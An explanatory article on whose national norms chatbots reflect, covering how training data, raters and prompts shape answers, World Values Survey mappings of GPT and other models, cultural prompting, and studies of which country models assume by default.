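# Whose national norms chatbots reflect on political and economic questions, and what this means for users outside the United States

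## How a chatbot comes to answer from one country's point of view

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, train the models behind nearly all chatbots. People almost everywhere use them, including for questions about politics and economics. The answers to many of these questions depend on the country, because countries organise wages, taxes, health care and political speech differently. Users seldom say which country they mean, so a specific answer has to be based on some country's arrangements, whether or not it names the country.

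Regional framing means taking the institutions, examples or values of one country or region for granted when answering a question. This can be appropriate, since an American who asks about "the Supreme Court" usually wants to hear about the American one. It becomes a problem when the person asking lives somewhere else, especially when nothing in the answer shows where its assumptions come from.

### Facts, examples and values

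The question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" presupposes a minimum fixed by law and a government with the power to raise it. According to EURES's *Minimum wages in the EU for 2026* (2026), an article from the European Union's job-mobility network, 22 of the 27 member states have a national minimum wage. In the other five (Austria, Denmark, Finland, Italy and Sweden), unions and employers negotiate pay between themselves, so the government has no national minimum wage to raise.

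Denmark does not want this gap filled. The debate there is about whether the state should have any role in setting wages. After the EU adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages in 2022, Denmark asked the EU's highest court to annul all of it. Sweden supported the case, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Court of Justice confirms validity of essential elements of 'minimum wages'*. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025) that it had kept most of the directive but struck out the list of criteria that governments with a statutory minimum had to consider when setting it.

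An answer to the minimum-wage question can rely on facts about one country, such as who sets pay, under which law and at what level. A reply that refers to "the federal minimum" describes the United States, and a Danish reader would be wrong to apply it to Denmark. Such errors are fairly easy to catch because anyone can look up the law.

A chatbot can also take its examples from one country. An often-cited study in the minimum-wage debate, by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage in the early 1990s, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania. An answer may cite that study accurately, without claiming that it applies elsewhere, and still leave a reader in Stockholm with evidence from a labour market quite unlike Sweden's. The framing is harder to notice because nothing in the answer is false.

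A chatbot's answer also depends on values. It may treat pay as a private matter between a worker and an employer, in which the state needs a good reason to interfere. It may instead be based on the state's duty to guarantee a decent living, or on the idea that unions and employers' organisations should set wages together without politicians. Facts about a country can't determine which of these is right. An answer can also combine facts about one country with values from another. For example, a chatbot might correctly say that Denmark has no statutory minimum wage, then add that this leaves low-paid Danes "unprotected", which judges a system of union agreements by the standards of a country where most workers have no such agreement.

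### How economies differ

A country's economic system is its established division of roles among markets, the state, employers and unions, including its taxes and welfare provision. The best-known classification of rich countries' systems comes from *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), by the political economists Peter Hall and David Soskice. The United States is the standard example of a liberal market economy, in which firms deal with workers, investors and each other mainly through competition and contracts. These firms hire and dismiss fairly freely and raise much of their money on stock markets. Germany is the standard example of a coordinated market economy, in which employers, unions and banks settle much of this by negotiation.

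Hall and Soskice also argue that the parts of each system support one another. A German firm that pays for a three-year apprenticeship takes a risk, since a rival could lure the trained worker away with better pay. Industry-wide wage agreements reduce that risk by giving the rival less reason to pay more. A policy taken from one system may therefore have different effects in another, and so may advice about that policy. In a country with few union agreements, a legal minimum wage directly sets the pay of many workers. Where agreements already cover most jobs, it may mainly change what unions have left to bargain over.

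Under what Germans call the social market economy, businesses compete in markets while the state enforces competition rules and runs broad social insurance. Germany left wages to bargaining for decades and introduced a general statutory minimum wage only in 2015. By 2026 only two EU countries had a higher one, according to *Germany has third-highest minimum wage in the EU* by Destatis, the German statistics office. Models are still trained on text written before 2015, which describes a Germany without such a law.

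The Nordic model combines strong unions and wide collective agreements with generous, tax-funded benefits. Hall and Soskice divide economies into only two types, which is coarse enough to group the Nordic countries with Germany. They drew up their scheme for rich democracies, so it does not cover China. China's leadership has called its system a socialist market economy since 1992. Markets set most prices, the state owns the largest banks and many of the biggest firms, and the Communist Party directs the whole system. China has minimum wages, but provincial governments set them, so even there "the government" in the question needs explaining.

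### How ordinary people divide money

Countries can have different institutions even when their people hold the same values. Americans may accept more inequality than Scandinavians only because they believe that the rich worked harder, or because they expect their government to waste whatever it redistributes. The two peoples would then disagree about facts but agree about what is fair. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart.

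The researchers first hired 1,334 people on an online labour market to do small tasks, and matched them in pairs. In each pair, one worker initially received $6 and the other nothing. The researchers then recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, roughly representative of their countries in age, gender and region, as "spectators". Each spectator considered one pair and, without knowing the workers' nationality, decided whether to move money from one worker to the other. The decision determined how much the two workers were paid.

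Almås and colleagues randomly assigned each spectator to one of three conditions. In the first, a lottery had decided which worker got the $6. In the second, the more productive worker had got it. In the third, a lottery had again decided, but giving the unlucky worker one dollar cost the lucky one two dollars. Americans and Norwegians saw the same information, so different beliefs about where the inequality came from could not explain any difference in how they divided the money.

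The researchers measured the inequality that a spectator left in place by dividing the gap between the two incomes by their sum. Leaving $6 and $0 gives 1, $4 and $2 gives one third, and an equal split gives 0. For two people, this equals the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally when luck decided | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally when productivity decided | 15.3% | 35.6% |
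| Split equally when luck decided and sharing was costly | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Average inequality left, all conditions | 0.43 | 0.24 |

In both countries, people accepted far more inequality when the better worker had earned it, and the cost of sharing hardly mattered. The countries differed in how many people held the views at either end of the range. About 29% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians acted on what the researchers call a libertarian view, that people may keep what they have even if they got it by luck. Another 15% of Americans and 36% of Norwegians fitted an egalitarian view, that both workers should get the same even if one did better. The view in between, that merit justifies a gap but luck does not, was the most common in both countries, with no significant difference between them.

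Spectators who left more inequality in place were also more likely to say that society should not aim to equalise incomes, and the link was equally strong in both countries. However, dividing six dollars between two strangers is very different from setting tax policy.

Americans who were not conservative left more inequality than Norwegian conservatives did (0.40 against 0.32). Conservatives left more inequality than others within each country, by 0.51 to 0.40 in the United States and 0.32 to 0.19 in Norway. A chatbot that steers between the American left and right may therefore sound neutral to Americans but well to the right of centre to Norwegians.

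The United States is not at the far end of the world's range, however. The same team and a fourth economist later repeated the exercise in 60 countries. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norwegians left the least inequality in that study and Chinese participants the most. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) finds that the view that only merit justifies a gap is most common in the West. *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the finished study, reports high acceptance of inequality due to luck in China and India, and warns against studying only "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. China officially calls its system a "socialist market economy", a name that would not lead one to expect the Chinese result, so a country's institutions can be a poor guide to what its people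 think is fair.

### How a country's norms get into a model

Norms enter a model at several stages. The earliest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. If the words "minimum wage" mostly occur near "Congress", "federal" and sums in dollars, the model will tend to write about the minimum wage in those terms, even if nobody intended it to. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, is a well-documented case. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-3's training text with figures for the world's languages. English made up about 93% of the training text and about 45% of the internet, and was the first language of 5% of people. The next most common languages in the training text were French, at 1.8%, and German, at 1.5%.

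These figures show a tilt towards English, but not necessarily towards America, because Britons, Australians, Indians, Nigerians and many Swedes also write in English. Johnson and colleagues treat the text as mainly American, which is plausible because Americans write so much of the English-language web, but a count of languages cannot establish it. Who publishes in a language matters as well as how much they publish, and in some languages state-controlled media supply a good part of the text.

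The next stage is post-training, in which the company uses examples and ratings to teach the model how to behave as an assistant. In the common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model is trained to predict their marks, and the company then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that would score well. For example, if one draft answer on the minimum wage compares Republican and Democratic arguments, and another begins with a question about which country the user means, an American rater may well find the first more helpful, while a Danish rater probably would not. Over many thousands of comparisons, small preferences like this shape how the model usually answers.

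So it matters who the raters are. Johnson and colleagues note that 74% of the raters for an early OpenAI dataset, meant to bring GPT-3's answers closer to human-rights principles, were US citizens. Raters can also come from outside the company's own country. Johnson and colleagues mention that companies sent rating work to Nigeria because labour there was cheap, and that this work influenced the models' English.

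Developers can use written principles in place of some of the raters' judgments. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, developed a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model judges draft answers against a list of principles and training then favours the drafts that fit them better. The list Anthropic published in 2023 drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included an instruction to choose answers that a non-Western audience would be least likely to find offensive. An advantage of a written list is that outsiders can read it and object to it. Critics have long faulted even the Universal Declaration for favouring Western liberal values.

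After training, a company can still steer the model with system instructions, text placed before the user's message that the user normally does not see. A Danish bank that builds a service on an American model could add a line saying that its customers live in Denmark. This is the cheapest way to steer a model and the easiest to reverse. System instructions can also introduce a country's point of view by accident, for instance when they include a date in American format or an American helpline number.

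Legal filters come last. This software checks the question, the answer or both, and blocks material that a country's law forbids or that the company's lawyers would rather avoid. The user then gets a refusal, in which the model declines to do what the user asked, or a stock sentence in place of an answer. The minimum-wage question would pass almost any filter, but a question about why China has no independent trade unions might be blocked in China.

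If a chatbot answers a Dane with American arguments, the cause may be the training text, the raters' preferences or a hidden instruction, and it is hard to tell which from the answer alone. One way to isolate the effect of pretraining is to examine a model that has had little other training.

### An early demonstration with GPT-3

Johnson and colleagues tested such a model in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when OpenAI gave a few academic researchers access to GPT-3. Nobody can repeat their tests exactly, because OpenAI was changing the model without notice while they worked and the version they used is no longer available. GPT-3 had also received very little of the post-training that shapes current chatbots, so the results show what pretraining alone could produce five years ago, not how chatbots answer today.

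The researchers had ties to ten countries between them. They chose well-known laws, speeches and philosophical works that expressed clear values, mostly from places where they had lived, and asked GPT-3 to summarise them. They used two of OpenAI's ready-made prompts. One was "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and the other asked for a summary for a second grader. They ran each English text three times with each prompt, then discussed whether the summaries preserved the original values.

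One text was section 3 of a 1996 Australian firearms law, passed after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. The passage calls owning and using a gun "a privilege that is conditional on the overriding need to ensure public safety" and lists strict controls, safe storage and a national approach as the law's aims. In one of the six runs, GPT-3's "summary" stated that the Australian government wanted to ban all automatic and semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and to make every owner prove a "genuine reason" for having a gun. It described this as a first step towards confiscating all firearms and "the end of the right to self-defense". It concluded that Australians should contact their representatives and "tell them to vote against this bill".

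The facts in that output are largely Australian. The passage mentions neither the ban nor the "genuine reason" test, but both are real features of Australian gun law, so GPT-3 must have picked them up in pretraining. The values are the reverse of those in the passage, and they closely resemble those of the American gun lobby. (The "bill" had by then been law for 25 years.)

That output was one of six. Four of the others kept the law's values reasonably well, and the fifth blamed the Greens, an Australian political party. Johnson and colleagues rightly reply that a fault in one answer out of six would reach many people once millions use a system, but six runs are too few to estimate how often it would happen. They also say they chose their examples as illustrations, not as a representative sample. The prompt may have contributed too, because "TL;DR" in online forums often introduces the writer's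 own opinion, and a model with so little post-training continues a text the way such texts usually continue.

Summaries of other texts were less accurate. Six of nine summaries of a passage by the French feminist Simone de Beauvoir lost or inverted her criticism of men who dream of taming women, and one of them turned it into dating advice about why women find "nice guys" dull. Only one of twelve summaries of a French government text on secularism kept its meaning. The meaning of a 2015 speech by the German chancellor Angela Merkel defending the admission of refugees changed in half of twenty runs, in one case into a plea for limiting immigration.

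GPT-3 clearly distorted these texts, but it is harder to show that it distorted them in an American direction. The researchers trace the Merkel output to American talk of scarcity and security, citing the World Values Survey, an international poll in which Americans were warier of immigration than Germans. But German politicians, including some in the Bavarian sister party of Merkel's own, were also demanding a cap on refugees in 2015, and GPT-3 had learned from German text as well as English. GPT-3 mangled the only American text among the main cases, a 1964 speech by the Black activist Malcolm X, so badly that the researchers chose not to print the results.

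By contrast, seven of GPT-3's eight summaries of a UN convention on women's rights kept its principle that women and men have the same right to decide how many children to have. They did so even though the United States is one of the few countries that have never ratified the convention. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated among many nations is harder to distort. GPT-3 may also have kept the principle because so many web pages repeat the convention's language.

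## Where chatbots fall on the World Values Survey's map

Johnson and colleagues judged GPT-3's values by reading and discussing its summaries, so other readers might have judged differently. Many researchers have since given models questionnaires that people in many countries have already answered, which lets them measure how far a model's answers are from those of whole populations. The World Values Survey is one of the questionnaires they use most.

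### The survey and its two axes

Social scientists have run the survey since 1981, in waves of about five years. They put the same questions to representative samples in about 100 countries, on subjects such as religion, family, politics, work and science. The latest completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022. A sister project, the European Values Study, asks many of the same questions in Europe, and researchers often pool the results.

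The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's questions to place countries on a map. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. People at the traditional end tend to say that God is important in their lives, that they are very proud of their nationality, that more respect for authority would be good and that abortion is hard to justify. They would also rather children learn obedience and religious faith than independence and determination.

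The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first. They are less happy, trust other people less, have seldom signed a petition and disapprove of homosexuality. People at the self-expression end give the opposite answers.

None of the ten questions is about taxes, wages or welfare. The closest to economic policy asks people to pick the two most important of four national goals, one of which is fighting rising prices. A country's place on the map is therefore a poor guide to its economic system. But the map does separate rich countries from one another. Sweden and the United States both score high on self-expression, but Sweden is among the most secular countries on the map, while the United States is more traditional than most rich countries because Americans are more religious and prouder of their nationality.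 A model that answered like a typical American would therefore not land next to one that answered like a typical Swede.

Researchers often sum up a model's position with the word WEIRD. The psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the label in 2010 to criticise their own field. Psychologists had drawn most of their subjects from rich Western societies, often from their own students, and had presented the results as facts about human beings in general. Yet people in these societies often turned out to be unusual by world standards. The same worry applies to a model that has learned mainly from their text. Sweden and the United States are both WEIRD, however, so a model can have WEIRD values without having American ones. (Whether some of those values are human rights that hold everywhere is a separate dispute.)

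### How ten answers become a point

The best-known study to place models on the map is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They later extended it to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. They first rebuilt the map from 393,536 people's answers, in four steps:

1. They put the ten answers on a common scale by subtracting the average over all respondents and dividing by the standard deviation. A typical answer then counts as 0, and an answer one standard deviation above it as 1.
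2. They ran a principal component analysis, which searches for weighted sums of the ten answers that capture as much as possible of the differences between people. Answers that tend to go together, such as thinking God important and rejecting abortion, get large weights in the same sum. The first two sums became the axes.
3. They rescaled each person's two sums with the survey's standard formulas: x = 1.81 × (first sum) + 0.38, and y = 1.61 × (second sum) − 0.01. A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular.
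4. They averaged x and y over the people in each country and survey year, then over the years. This gave them points for 107 countries and territories.

Tao and colleagues asked the models the same ten questions in English and allowed only a number or a listed option as the reply. They converted the replies into points on the map using the averages, standard deviations and weights from the human data, so the models did not affect the position of the axes. They measured the gap between a model and a country as the straight-line distance between their points.

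Each question followed an instruction such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". Because small changes in wording can alter a model's reply, the researchers tried ten versions, with phrases like "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the results. (They managed only one version for GPT-3 before OpenAI withdrew it.)

The instruction makes the points harder to interpret. The average respondent in the pooled surveys lies, by construction, at about x = 0.38 and y = −0.01. A model that portrayed an average human being accurately would land near there. One that lands near Sweden instead may be expressing something like values of its own, or it may be wrong about what most people think. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so neighbours on the map can still disagree about a great deal.

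### Five GPT models, 2020 to 2024

All five models landed towards the self-expression end. Their nearest neighbours were English-speaking countries and what the survey's researchers call Protestant Europe, which includes the Nordic countries and the Netherlands. Mostly Muslim and African countries were furthest away. Tao and colleagues give these distances for the four newer models:

| Model | Nearest | Furthest |
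|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58), Denmark (0.74) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04), Ghana (4.99) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97), New Zealand (0.98) | Jordan (4.19), Moldova (4.17), Tunisia (4.11) |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28), Iceland (0.31) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22), Tunisia (4.16) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21), Netherlands (0.45) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00), Ghana (3.95) |

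The United States does not appear in the "nearest" column, although an American company trained all of these models, largely on English text. On moral questions, the models answered more like northern Europeans than like Americans.

The models differed more from one another on the traditional-to-secular axis but showed no trend over time. GPT-3 was close to the global average, and GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5-turbo with human ratings, and Tao and colleagues suspect that the raters' values caused some of the shift. They could not test this because OpenAI has published few details of how it trained its later models.

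### Twenty-five models in 2026

The Economist gave the survey's questions to a much wider and newer set of models for its article "AI models' values are very different from most people's" (25 June 2026). According to a summary by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, *AI Worldviews* (2026), most of the 25 models fell in the map's self-expression half, clustered in its secular corner, far from the populations of most countries. The Economist also tested models on questions for American voters, which are a better guide to the models' economic views.

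Chinese and American models did not form separate groups on the map, as they would if models simply took on the values of the country that made them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were neighbours at the far end of self-expression. GPT-4o, made by OpenAI in San Francisco, and DeepSeek R1, made in Hangzhou, were in almost the same place. Yet DeepSeek R1 and the same company's newer V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the models' range from traditional to secular. Grok, from Elon Musk's American company xAI, stood apart from the rest on the traditional side.

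Tunguz attributes the closeness of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 to shared training data and similar raters, and the gap between R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash to different post-training choices. Both explanations are plausible, but a map of finished models is not enough to confirm them, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows everything that changed between its two models.

*AI Bias* reports meaningful differences among the American models GPT and Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on World Values Survey questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. These findings can both be right, since models may differ from one another and still all be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. But that closeness is only weak evidence that a model's values are American, because most Europeans would also be closer to Americans than to Chinese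 people.

### American, or Western in general?

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) covers ten models and eleven countries, and finds that the models' answers lean towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. People in these four countries also answer much like one another. This makes it hard to tell which of them a model learned from, because a model that matches the Dutch will match Americans fairly well too. Chinese people's answers, by contrast, do not closely resemble those of any other country in the study.

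Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested models for an American lean. They prompted models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, without naming a country, to imagine surveying a group of random people on a topic and to report the replies. A second model labelled each imaginary reply as for, against or neither. Each topic's score was the share in favour among the replies that took a side, so seven for, one against and two neither gave 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers calculated the same share for real respondents in each country, then checked how similarly the model and the country ranked the topics. They counted a model as US-centric in a language if it matched Americans better than it matched people in the countries where that language is native.

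All nine models were US-centric in English and Portuguese, but only one was US-centric in Danish and none was in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that the training text explains the difference. Almost all Danish text comes from Denmark, so a model would learn Danish values along with the language. English and Portuguese text comes from many countries, and in those languages the model would default to American values.

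A simpler explanation, though, is that the models express roughly north-western European values in every language. Such models would match Danes and Dutch people better than Americans, and would match Americans better than Brazilians or the average of English-speaking countries as different as Britain and Kenya. This would account for the results in all four languages even if the language of the question made little difference. Denmark and the Netherlands were also among the countries that GPT models resembled in Tao and colleagues' English-language test. Rystrøm and colleagues found that the models' answers varied with the language, but not that they moved closer to the values of the matching country. They propose testing Japanese, which is also the language of a single country, but one outside Europe. If they are right about the text, models asked questions in Japanese should answer as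 Japanese people do.

A study with far more languages gives some support to the simpler explanation. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, how justifiable thirteen actions are, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The actions included fare dodging, abortion, divorce and political violence. They used the survey's wording in each country's languages, asked each question ten times and weighted the languages by how many survey respondents had used each. For Estonia, Estonian counted for about 76% and Russian for 24%.

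The model's answers changed with the language, but they still matched the population best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Japanese, Korean and Polish are each spoken mainly in one country, so if uniform text were enough to give a model local values, we would expect a good match well beyond Western Europe. The evidence is indirect because the two teams used different models and methods.

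Vicario and colleagues also measured what happens to the moral distance between countries. For each pair of countries they took the differences between their scores on the thirteen items, squared and averaged them, and took the square root. They did this once with people's answers and once with the model's answers in those countries' languages. In the model's version, WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were closer together than they really are. Countries within each group were mostly a little further apart, except where they shared a language. (That exception follows from the method, because the model gets one score for Spanish whether the country is Chile or Mexico.)

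The convergence came mainly from the model's answers about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, which clustered around the values of WEIRD countries in nearly every language. One passage in the paper contradicts this by describing the model as stricter than people in non-WEIRD countries. People in WEIRD countries are more accepting on these topics, so a model whose answers cluster around their values should be more permissive than people elsewhere.

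The model condemned benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating and bribery almost without exception, and was stricter than the population of most countries, WEIRD or not. On political violence, which people reject nearly everywhere, its answers were generally more permissive than people's and varied more from country to country. Neither pattern matches American norms, or Western norms more broadly. Training a model not to help with fraud might well lead it to rate fare dodging as never justifiable, but this study cannot show that this is what happened.

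### Telling the model which country to answer for

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country would. Tao and colleagues repeated the ten questions for all 107 countries and territories, telling the models to answer as "an average human being born in" each one and living there. The average distance between the models' answers and those of the real populations fell from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o, from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4, and from 2.71 to 1.77 for GPT-4-turbo. Naming the country brought the answers closer for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model.

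The improvement was largest where the default answers had been furthest off. When GPT-4o was told to answer as a Jordanian, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But naming the country made the answers less accurate for some places. The distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan, and the answers for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra also got much worse. Even after the improvement, GPT-4o's answers for the typical country were still about as far from that country as its default answers were from Uruguay.

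*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested whether using the local language works as well as naming the country. Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers put 63 questions to ten models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the Hofstede Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that grew out of surveys of a multinational company's employees and scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. Native speakers checked the translations into ten languages. The researchers varied the language of the prompt, the nationality the model should adopt, or both.

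Naming a nationality worked better than changing the language. On individualism, for example, the researchers correlated the models' scores for the eleven countries with the countries' real scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average correlation was 0.36 when only the language changed, and 0.78 when an English prompt asked for the perspective of, say, a Turkish or Brazilian person. On indulgence, which measures how freely people enjoy themselves, the average correlations were 0.02 and 0.66. Naming the nationality and changing the language together was no better than naming the nationality in English.

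But the models still leaned towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan under every kind of prompt, whichever of the three regions they came from. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some issues of social tolerance. Countries differ more over homosexuality than over any other World Values Survey question in the study. The researchers measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the countries' average answers by their mean. The ratio was 0.59 for real people, compared with 0.10 for the models when only the language changed and 0.29 when an English prompt named the nationality. For abortion the figures were 0.45, 0.07 and 0.18. So the models' answers changed with the prompt, but on the most divisive moral questions they varied much less than the answers of real populations.

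When models do answer as someone from a particular country, the result can be a caricature. Asked about an ideal job from the perspective of a Dutch person, Gemini described running bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama, Meta's model, began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites an earlier Anthropic study that also found that naming a country could bring a model's answers closer to those of people there but risked stereotypes.

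Cultural prompting also works only if someone names the country, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that users are unlikely to do this. A business with customers in several countries would first have to know which country each question is about.

### How far survey answers can be trusted

All of this evidence comes from asking models to fill in questionnaires or to imagine other people doing so. Many researchers doubt that the results mean much. Paul Röttger and colleagues argued this in 2024 using the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on a left-right and an authoritarian-libertarian axis. Most earlier researchers had forced models to choose one of the quiz's options. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave different answers when they did not have to choose, and that answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice and phrased the question. Answers changed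 again when the models could write freely, as they do for real users.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell extended the criticism to cultural values in 2025. If a survey is to show that a model shares a country's values, the result should hold when the format changes, agreement with the country on some topics should predict agreement on others, and the model should reliably take a country's perspective when told to. In their tests, models often failed to meet all three conditions, so a researcher could reach quite different conclusions by making small changes to the method.

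The survey studies contain examples of the problem. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that GPT-4 sometimes answered that leisure was very important, and at other times that it was not at all important because an AI needs no leisure. The study dropped all prompts that did not ask for a human perspective. Translation adds further differences. The Arabic version of the survey renders "having casual sex" as sex outside a formal relationship, which is a different question. Rystrøm and colleagues found that models' scores for the same topic were less consistent across attempts than scores from repeated samples of real people.

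More recent evidence suggests that at least some tests give stable results. The Russian news report *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) describes 16 leading models taking the same political test dozens of times. Reordering and rewording the questions hardly changed the results, and 15 of the models kept landing in the same part of the political spectrum. This is evidence against the idea that the answers are mostly noise, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody uses a chatbot to fill in questionnaires.

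The exact positions on the map are not very reliable. Tao and colleagues varied their wording only by changing the description of the respondent, and they kept the format and the order of the options the same. With another format, GPT-4o might have been nearer to Denmark than to Finland. Small gaps between models on The Economist's map are similarly unreliable, as is the conclusion that two models are nearly alike because they are close together on two axes.

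The broad lean holds up much better. Random instability would scatter models across the map or pull them towards the middle of each scale, not keep putting them on the same side. A habit of choosing the first option could push all the answers one way, but Rystrøm and colleagues offered no options and still found that the models matched some Western countries better than Brazil and Portugal. The lean is also large, with GPT-4o about 4 points from Jordan and Libya and less than half a point from the countries nearest to it. The lean is clearest on questions such as sexuality and abortion. On many other topics, the evidence is weaker or points in a different direction.

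Tao and colleagues caution that survey answers may not predict what a model does in everyday conversation. A chatbot that gives abortion a high number on a ten-point scale may still describe Jordanian law correctly when a Jordanian asks about abortion. Another may choose the middle of every scale and still assume that the user is in the United States.

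## Which country an answer assumes: no country named, a country named, a change of language

People who ask a chatbot for an explanation, an example or advice often give no clue to their country except the language they write in. Sometimes they add a country label, such as "I am from India". Researchers can change one of these cues, keep the rest of the question the same and see whether the answer changes.

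### When nobody names a country

Older models often answered for the wrong country. Wang, Jiao and colleagues reported in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2024) that GPT models often gave answers from English-speaking culture when people asked in other languages about topics such as holidays and songs.

More recent models usually pick a country where people speak the language of the question. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) used GPT-5.1 to help write 1,320 open questions on 66 topics, from cooking and etiquette to law and inequality, and removed any that hinted at a location. They put the questions in 24 languages to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and told the models to choose a place to answer about. They then used GPT-4o-mini to list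 up to five countries for each of the roughly 250,000 answers. It identified the right country in about 98% of the 264 answers they checked by hand.

Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of the mentions were of countries where the language of the question is official. The table gives this share for some of the languages, with all eight models combined.

| Language of the question | Own-country share | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States | Different countries mentioned (average per model) |
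|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 2,893 | 2,028 | 157 |
| Chinese | 48% | 2,064 | 1,460 | 142 |
| Korean | 59% | 1,064 | 1,308 | 112 |
| German | 70% | 485 | 237 | 122 |
| Hindi | 70% | 94 | 104 | 56 |
| Portuguese | 73% | 479 | 442 | 114 |
| Swahili | 78% | 230 | 389 | 89 |
| Assamese | 83% | 41 | 53 | 41 |

The models tended to mention more countries in languages with more text on the web. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues ranked the 24 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many companies use for pretraining, and by the number of countries the models mentioned in each language. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.84.

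When several countries share a language, the language alone doesn't identify the user's country. In Portuguese, Brazil received 80% of the own-country mentions, leaving 20% for Portugal, Angola, Mozambique and the other Portuguese-speaking countries. Someone in Lisbon could therefore get an answer about the wrong country even when the model takes the language into account.

Excluding mentions of a language's own country, Japan came first overall. It led in five of the eight models and the United States led in two, with one tie. "Obsessed" is a strong word for this, because in the average language other than Japanese, Japan came up only 577 times in more than 10,000 answers. Much of its lead also comes from English, where the exclusion removes the United States from the comparison. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, each led in eleven. Japan was ahead mostly in widely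 used languages such as French and Russian, and the United States in languages such as Swahili, Persian and Bengali.

Japan's lead came from subjects like food, art and manners, while the United States was the most frequent foreign example on economy, politics, history and geography. So a question asked in German about wages or elections would most likely get an answer about Germany, but if the answer used another country, it would be the United States more often than any other.

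These results are a limited guide to ordinary use because the models were instructed to choose a place. Their answers show which country each model defaults to and name that country, so the reader can see where the example comes from. A chatbot that explains "how unemployment benefits work" may assume a country without naming it, which this experiment could not detect. Several of the models were also small or already old when the study appeared.

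### How post-training narrows the choice

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also examined when in training the preference for a few countries appears. For eight openly available models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, they compared the base model, which has only gone through pretraining, with the finished assistant. They made this comparison only in English.

On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341 out of 1,320 questions, and mentions of India fell from 146 to 92. The finished models mentioned more countries (149 compared with 116) but spread their mentions less evenly. Normalised entropy, a measure of evenness, fell from 0.73 to 0.65. It is 1 when every country that appears gets the same number of mentions and approaches 0 as one country gets nearly all of them.

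They conclude that post-training pushes models towards both Japan and the United States, whichever country the model comes from. Their counts support this for Japan, which was mentioned more often after post-training in all eight models. Mentions of the United States rose in four models but fell in the other four, and the average rose only from 299 to 343. The finished models also answered about a fifth more of the questions than the base models did, so the American share of the answers did not grow.

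Alibaba's Qwen models fit the conclusion least well. Mentions of the United States fell in all three Qwen models during post-training, while mentions of China rose from 32 to 310 in the smallest and roughly tripled or quadrupled in the others. In the five American and French models, mentions of China fell. This looks more like a shift towards the developer's home country, at least for examples given in English.

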